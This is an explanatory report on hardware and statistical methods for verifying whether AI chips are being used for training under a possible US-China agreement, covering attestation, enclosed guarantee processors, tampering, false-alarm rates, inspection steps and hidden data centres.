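Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. NVIDIA sells this feature on its GPUs as confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how a customer can check such a machine before trusting it. The factory fuses a private key into each GPU. At startup, the GPU and the server's main processor produce a signed report on their hardware and software, and a checking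 service compares it with a list of known good values. If everything matches, the customer sends the machine secrets such as the key that decrypts a model.

A verifier could use the same report to learn which software a chip started with. That wouldn't show whether the chip is training, because standard AI software can do both training and inference. The verifier would have to accept only programs that lack the code for a backward pass and can't load other code, or require a monitoring program to run alongside the operator's own. The first option would be strict but simple. Its main drawback is that the verifier would have to approve the software again after every update, and AI companies update their software frequently.

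The check also typically runs only once, at startup, so it does not record what the chip does afterwards. Any such record has to come from the approved software.

### More than one GPU

NVIDIA's documentation shows that confidential computing now works across several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that it does not yet, which would rule it out for large models. That outdated claim comes from a remark by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

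| Chip generation | GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted traffic between the GPUs? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Up to 8 | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Rubin | 72 | Yes |

The statement was already wrong when the paper came out in April 2026. A month earlier, the cloud company Corvex (2026) had announced that it was using the encrypted Blackwell version in production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the 72-GPU version, which protects a whole rack as a single unit, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

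The paper's broader point about scale still holds after the correction. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would use about 1,400 of these racks, and a verifier would need a way to combine their reports into one statement about the run. The technology suits inference better, since a single rack can hold a very large model and serve customers without relying on other racks.

The protection reduces speed only slightly. On an eight-GPU server running a model with 397 billion weights, NVIDIA found that it lowered output by 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA tested only inference, so the slowdown for training could differ.

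### A yes or no on training

Lucid Computing wants to limit what attestation reveals. According to Free Times, its software would run inside the trusted execution environment and tell outsiders only whether the chip is running a particular model, or whether it is training. This would put an information barrier on the chip itself, so the two sides would not have to agree on a separate device.

The company's first test system shows what such an answer might depend on. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting the technology to two existing servers with eight H100s each, to check three claims:

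- where the chips are, using an identity built into the hardware
- what the chips are doing, by comparing a list of jobs with the chips' telemetry
- which model is loaded, using attestation

Only the last of these comes directly from the trusted execution environment. If the yes or no on training relies on telemetry, a disguise that fools a telemetry classifier would produce a false "no" with a valid signature. Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists a hash of the model's weights among the things it attests. Rehashing the weights every hour would be a stronger test than telemetry, for the same reason Shavit's snapshots would be, but nothing indicates that the company plans to do this.

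Lucid Computing presents the problem as one that still needs research. MATS, a research training programme, describes projects with the company's co-founder on its page *Lucid Computing*. The research topics include how to verify AI workloads in hardware and what an attacker with physical access could achieve.

### Hardware that can refuse

Petrie and colleagues proposed a device that could enforce rules as well as check them, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds one or more AI chips together with a simpler computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chips pass through the guarantee processor, which can examine them, encrypt them and keep records.

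The guarantee processors in a cluster can identify one another and add up their records. The verifier would then receive a single statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed number of operations to train, without learning the actual number. The devices could also confirm that nobody had ever used them to train a model above some limit, a kind of negative claim that outside monitors struggle to support.

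Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device can distinguish permitted from forbidden uses only when the computations differ. A search for software flaws, for example, looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Training and inference are different computations, so they should be among the easier cases. However, the team still lists accurate logging of a chip's operations and checking them against a rule on the spot as research to be done.

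The guarantee processor would enforce a rule by stopping the AI chip from working. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could, with all of them having to sign any change. If someone forces the enclosure open, a separate circuit erases the chip's keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

Some parts of this could be added to machines already in use. Petrie and colleagues suggest an early version in which a custom network card acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Suitable hardware is starting to appear. NVIDIA's network processor for its Rubin racks controls all traffic into and out of each unit, and software on the main computer can't access it. The cloud provider currently controls this processor, so someone else would have to control it when the provider is under suspicion.

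O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler form of enforcement, in which a chip needs a digital licence to keep running. Each licence covers a fixed amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another. The simplest meter counts the chip's clock ticks, which pass at the same rate in training and inference. The licence would therefore limit all computing, including the inference that the rules are supposed to leave unrestricted. Metering traffic between chips would target training more closely.

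### Slowing chosen kinds of work

A chip could also slow some kinds of work more than others. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents controls designed to do this. They are meant to slow an AI system that starts behaving dangerously, while everything else on the machine keeps running.

Their controls act on the chip's memory system. In simulations of an A100, they reduced one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level. Shrinking the L2 cache, a small, fast memory shared by the whole chip, slowed the main calculation in prefill by up to 80% and hardly affected decode. Prefill reuses the same data many times, and with a small cache the chip has to keep fetching it from slower memory. Making the cache eight times slower to respond hardly affected prefill but slowed decode by 80%, because decode has little arithmetic to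 do while it waits.

The experiments did not include training. Training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow both. A chip reserved for decode might therefore run permanently with a small cache, serving customers normally but training at perhaps a fifth of its usual speed. This would slow a cheat without stopping them. Scher and Thiergart want forbidden runs to take about a hundred times longer, though some combinations of controls have a larger effect than each control alone.

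The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit memory cells to a chip, a negligible number, but they can't be added to existing chips. Ma and colleagues leave it to others to decide when to use the controls. Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting such a mechanism to a classifier like theirs, so that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. Every false alarm would then slow down a lawful customer before anyone had looked at the evidence.

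| Mechanism | What the verifier learns | What exists today | What is missing | Possible on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Size, data and methods of each training run | Signed firmware on recent chips | Logging firmware, a reliable transcript check, a register of chips | Perhaps, through new firmware on recent chips |
| Signed counters | Genuine readings, or a classifier's answer | Counters and signing keys | A protected path between the two | Partly, with weaker protection |
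| Attestation | Which software started | Commercial products for up to 72 GPUs | Approved monitoring software, a way to combine racks | Yes, from the H100 on |
| FlexHEG | Almost any technical claim about the work | Some components | The enclosure, the guarantee processor, the rules | A weaker version |
| Selective slowing | Nothing | Simulations | A new chip and something to trigger it | No |

### When the owner attacks the chip

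An operator can keep a chip in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. An owner who extracted the private key could sign any reading it wanted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists a series of successful attacks on an older product, Intel's SGX, which provides a protected area on ordinary processors.

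How much this matters depends on what the owner fears. O'Gara and colleagues use a three-level scale of attackers. At the lowest level, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. At the middle level, they will spend a great deal but still must avoid discovery. At the top level, they don't care whether they are discovered.

Hardware that can be broken is good enough against the first two kinds of attacker if breaking it leaves traces. Most physical attacks damage the chip or its packaging, and seals can make the damage easier to find. Inspectors who already visit a random sample of chips to read their logs can check for damage at the same time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that making tampering detectable is the right standard for a treaty and compares it with the IAEA's approach to nuclear material.

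AI chips are harder to seal than a container of plutonium. They give off a lot of heat, which the enclosure has to let out. Some chips in a large cluster are also always failing, so technicians have a legitimate reason to break seals each time they replace one.

Traces of tampering do not deter a government that has decided to leave an agreement openly. Its chips could still erase their keys or disable themselves when someone opened them, which would delay the government if the mechanism worked on thousands of chips at once. The verifier would at least know something had happened, because the signed reports would stop.

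### Whose chip, and whose keys?

Even a perfectly secure chip would be of little use if one side distrusted its maker. In NVIDIA's system, an American company installs the keys, signs the firmware and runs the service that checks the reports. China would have to trust that none of these contained a backdoor. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips, whose maker could sign firmware that skips the logging. Shavit considers this kind of collusion between a chip maker and an operator a particular risk when the operator is a powerful state.

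China already cites US lawmakers' 2025 suggestion to track and remotely disable AI chips as a reason for distrust. Those lawmakers were not proposing to check for training, but from the outside, it may be hard to tell a chip that can report on its work from one that can switch itself off on command, and some designs do both.

One reply is to limit a flexHEG to verification and leave out enforcement, which Petrie and colleagues say is possible. They also keep the self-destruct circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But their design could still allow a remote shutdown. To keep security and rules up to date, the guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and block the AI chip until it arrived, so whoever refused to sign the update could shut down every chip. Requiring several states to sign would prevent one of them from imposing a rule alone, but it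 could also let a few of them stop the others' computing by withholding their signatures.

Publishing the design would help with the fear of backdoors, because both sides could study it. Open-source versions of the most sensitive component already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. A factory could still build something different, so Petrie and colleagues also propose having experts take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. Rivals would need to watch the production lines as well.

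The two sides can also do without a shared chip. In the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, each side brings its own equipment and checks the other's. A current probe belongs to the verifier alone. These devices avoid the argument over who made the processor, but they collect less information than a component inside the chip could.

A trustworthy chip reports only on itself, so the verifier also needs a list of all the others. Because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, Shavit would start the list at the factory and update it with every sale. Smuggling suggests that such a list could miss many chips. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those were all H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26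 operations in under a week. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to verify where exported chips are. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the most cost-effective method was to time signals between a chip and trusted servers, though this has serious limitations.

### The chips already in use

New hardware spreads slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, operators would keep buying chips without the new features. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see less promise in mechanisms that require a redesigned chip and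 highly value any that work with existing chips.

Attestation has the clearest early lead among verification methods built into the chip, because companies already pay for it to protect their models and their customers' data. That demand was enough, without any treaty, to extend attestation from one GPU to groups of 72. But few customers need protection against the chip's owner, so commercial demand won't necessarily lead to it.

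The system can still work if older chips remain outside it, but those chips determine how small a training run it can reliably detect. Shavit expects them to matter less as faster chips replace them. However, better algorithms make a stock of old chips more useful, because they reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

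## From an alarm to a finding about a data centre

A detector that is right about one chip 98% of the time can still leave a verifier unsure what a whole data centre is doing. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built from chip counters wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows in which a chip was not training. Suppose a verifier applies it to 10,000 chips that do nothing but inference. In each window the classifier would flag about

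10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 chips.

A day has 2,880 such windows, so the verifier would receive about 881,000 false flags a day. The real number could be higher or lower, because Rahman and Tajdari measured the rate on all their non-training work, including cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, not on inference alone.

The classifier flags 98.9% of training windows, about 32 times its rate for other work, so a flag multiplies the odds of training by about 32. If one chip in 1,000 is training, a flag raises the probability that a given chip is training from 0.1% to about 3%.

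### Waiting for more flags

The simplest remedy is to ignore isolated flags, because training a large model takes weeks, while a chance error should soon pass. The verifier could act only on six flags in a row. If errors in different windows were independent, a chip doing inference would produce such a run with probability 0.0306⁶, or less than one in a billion. Across all 10,000 chips, that would happen about once in six weeks. The rule would delay detection only slightly, since six windows last three minutes. Even with the disguise that the classifier caught 43% of the time, a run of six flags would occur after about 2.3 hours on average.

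The verifier can also check whether several chips are flagged at the same time, because large training runs use many at once. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of eight. If errors are independent from chip to chip, six or more chips in the same server would be wrongly flagged together about once every 13 days across all 1,250 servers.

But errors are unlikely to be independent. A chip may run the same program for hours, and if the classifier mistakes that program for training once, it will probably do so again. The chips in a server often share one model, so the classifier may misjudge all eight together. The last column of the table shows how much this could matter. For the rules about consecutive windows, it assumes that after one false flag, the next window has a 90% chance of being falsely flagged too. For the server rule, it assumes that the classifier is always wrong about all eight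 chips or none.

| Rule | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| One chip flagged in one window | 881,000 | 881,000 |
| One chip flagged in three windows in a row | 825 | 714,000 |
| One chip flagged in six windows in a row | 0.02 | 520,000 |
| At least six of a server's eight chips flagged in one window | 0.08 | 110,000 |

These figures count every window in which the rule is met. Merging consecutive alarms on the same chip would reduce the 520,000 alarms to about 52,000 separate incidents, which is still far too many.

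The 90% is an invented figure, but Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that errors do persist. If errors in separate 30-second windows were independent, a majority vote of three windows would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Yet when Rahman and Tajdari lengthened the window from 15 seconds to as much as 120, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. The classifier seems to misclassify certain jobs however long the window is. The two researchers did not test this directly, and nobody has measured how errors cluster in a working data centre.

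A verifier might instead ignore individual chips and watch the total number of flags. With n chips, a false-alarm rate of p and an average correlation of ρ between the errors of any two chips, the standard deviation of the total is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

With no correlation, the standard deviation is 17 flags. A training run on 90 of the 10,000 chips would add about 86 flags, or five standard deviations, and would stand out in a single window. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 173, and a run would need about 900 chips to stand out as clearly. At 40% of their rated speed, 900 H100s would reach 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, in about a month. Monitoring a larger site doesn't help, because the number of chips that could be used for training without being detected grows almost in proportion to the size of the site.

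Linked errors do make investigation easier. If the classifier misjudges 300 chips because they all run the same unusual program, the operator can explain all 300 at once, and the verifier can add recordings of that program to the classifier's training data. The verifier must then check that the operator doesn't use the explanation to hide something else.

### Two thresholds

The verifier has to decide how high the classifier's probability of training must be to raise an alarm. Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a missed run costs M. Raising an alarm is worthwhile if the probability is above

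F / (F + M).

A treaty inspector who thinks missing a training run is 99 times as bad as asking a needless question should act when the probability of training exceeds 1%. A cloud provider who thinks wrongly reporting a customer is four times as bad as missing a run should act only when it exceeds 80%. Both could use the same classifier, but they would first have to adjust its probabilities, because Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they built it, and training may be rare at a particular site.

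The inspector's low threshold makes sense only if the first response to an alarm is a minor step. If every alarm led to a public accusation against a foreign government, false alarms would harm the inspector far more than they harm the provider. Missing a single chip matters little to the inspector, since a run large enough to breach a treaty occupies hundreds or thousands. The inspector could reasonably demand strong evidence about any one chip and much weaker evidence about a large group acting together. A provider can't rely on large groups in the same way, because its alarms concern named customers, some of whom rent only a few chips. But it can ask the customer about an alarm before reporting anything.

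### Treating an anomaly as a question

According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, commonly responds to certain ambiguous findings by taking a facility's physical inventory again. This is slow and expensive, but it gives the state a chance to account for its material before anyone alleges a breach. If the evidence still points to non-compliance, the agency reports the case, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to states.

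For a data centre, the equivalent of a new inventory would be an account of what every flagged chip did during the hours in question. Baker and colleagues propose a ladder of responses for ambiguous findings in general. Applied to a training alarm, it might look like this, from least to most intrusive:

1. The verifier asks the operator what the chips were running. Arms-control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for such questions, so that the two sides can clear up misunderstandings quietly.
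2. The verifier looks harder with the tools it already has. It could sample more of the flagged chips, ask for detailed readings instead of a yes or no, and compare them with the building's power meter.
3. A facility that both sides accept re-runs some of the recorded work from the flagged hours.
4. Technicians attach current probes, like the one that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, to some of the flagged chips. A probe can't show what a chip did before it arrived.
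5. People examine the code, beginning with the operator's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier's inspectors. Visiting without such access would achieve little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.
6. The operator switches off some or all of its chips while the investigation continues. This stops any breach on those chips but could be extremely expensive.

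A new test is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the last one. In the example above, a flag raised the chance of training from 0.1% to 3%. A second flag from a test with the same error rates but unrelated errors would raise it to 51%, and a third such flag would raise it to 97%. Running the same classifier again might barely change the estimate.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if an operator refuses to cooperate, an agreement could treat the refusal as a breach in its own right or as a sign of a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A verifier could then reach a finding without proving that any chip had trained a model. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state can't commit a large violation as a series of small, doubtful ones.

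Even clear proof of training doesn't show whether the customer, the cloud provider or the government was responsible. Baker and colleagues would settle this with reporting duties. Providers and host governments should normally discover a breach before an international inspector does, so a provider that failed to report one might be complicit.

### Data centres without monitors

A workload monitor cannot detect anything in a data centre it is not attached to, so even a perfect detector on every declared chip would reveal nothing about a second building full of undeclared ones.

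Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task. They describe six layers of verification, meant to be largely independent, for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Each layer has to deal with both known and hidden chips, but the technical layers need different equipment for the two.

| Layer | Known chips | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
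| 2. Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Taps can't help; tracking chips from the factory or locking servers might |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, combined with re-runs of declared work | Sensors can't help; the same two additions might |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations or hidden jobs | Staff, builders or suppliers report the site |
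| 5. Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts of the work | Staff give inconsistent accounts of chips or buildings |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence of hidden work | Agencies look for the site, with or without cooperation |

Baker and colleagues list workload classification, such as training detection, as a supplement to the six layers, because knowing that a chip is training doesn't show whether the model is permitted. They see a use for it under rules that apply only to development. If cloud providers could reliably separate training from other work, the verifier would need to examine only the training in detail.

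An operator who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. If monitors catch 99% of forbidden runs on declared chips but the verifier finds only 30% of hidden sites, the operator will build a hidden site, and the whole system will be about 30% effective. Past a certain point, improving the search for hidden sites helps more than improving the training detector.

The most direct way to find hidden chips is to check the location and owner of a random sample of all chips, from the factory until their destruction. Satellite images can help find large buildings, but an operator could put a data centre underground or underwater. The IAEA checks the designs of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same for declared data centres.

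Hiding a site also requires people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A hidden site would need builders, suppliers and maintenance workers as well. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 30 carefully chosen people, it falls to 26%. These chances might not be independent, since a government that frightens one employee into silence probably frightens the others too. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people involved. National intelligence agencies don't depend on people volunteering information, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies.

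Some chips will be in countries outside the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and Daley writes that for an agreement between the United States and China to work, other countries that host chips and cloud services would need to cooperate.

### How far governments have got

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to open a new dialogue on AI, but their public agreements have not covered what each country's chips are doing. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes AI safety talks as one of the main results of the Beijing summit in May. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal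 did not include chip export controls.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system later that month. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the US lead. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents' next meeting, planned for Shenzhen later that month, was meant to advance the new dialogue.

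An alert channel depends on each government reporting on itself, and either government may lack the information to do so. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

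Neither China nor the United States gives outside evaluators a legal right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but that the rules don't provide for continuing independent access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such access in the United States.

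Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, discusses how the two countries could turn shared commitments into claims that each can check. It groups verification methods into three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It concludes that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry.

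Official trials have so far tested related technology more than workload verification itself. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran a pilot that used confidential computing to evaluate an AI model without exposing private information. The pilot didn't try to identify what a chip was doing. The government-funded test site at Lucid Computing comes closer to workload verification, but it is a laboratory for attacking verification methods. Governments do not appear to have tried these methods on each other's working data centres.

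### Start with trials, or wait?

One reason to start now is that the UN board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and install. The board recommends beginning with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. It describes one scheme in which developers would announce a large training run in advance and cloud providers would check for the announcement before renting out the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. An article in Lawfare argues that confidential computing is probably good enough to begin with, and that companies and governments could use the UK pilot's approach at scale today.

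Trials are also cheap compared with the agreements they might make possible. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster development of verification technology, which they think would be worthwhile even if the risks of automated AI research turned out to be small. Amodo Design reports that leading figures from all the major developers made a similar request on July 28, 2026, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

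A voluntary trial could provide the missing measurement of how training detectors' errors cluster. A cloud provider could run a detector on several thousand chips for a month, compare every alarm with its own records, and publish the number of false alarms and their causes. The trial wouldn't need tamper-proof hardware, because the provider would have no reason to tamper with its own trial.

One reason for caution is that a trial among willing participants doesn't test the hardest part. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, and the best results for a whole building come from a simulation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress. They also note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. The UN board adds that confidential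 computing is probably not secure against everything a state could do. If an agreement relied on these tools, a country could secretly break it by training while others complied.

Better tools would not resolve the conflict Daley describes between assurance and secrecy either, so a promising trial could encourage governments to sign an agreement whose inspections they later refuse.

These arguments are compatible because one is about experiments and the other about treaties. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, then test attacks by the best available experts, and only then large-scale manufacture. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner because they need no new hardware.

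Daley's hypothetical agreement would require countries to declare large training runs but would not limit them. Its purpose would be to warn each side of the other's progress. Some errors would be easier to tolerate than under a ban, because an alarm would first lead to a request for an explanation. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only while neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival.
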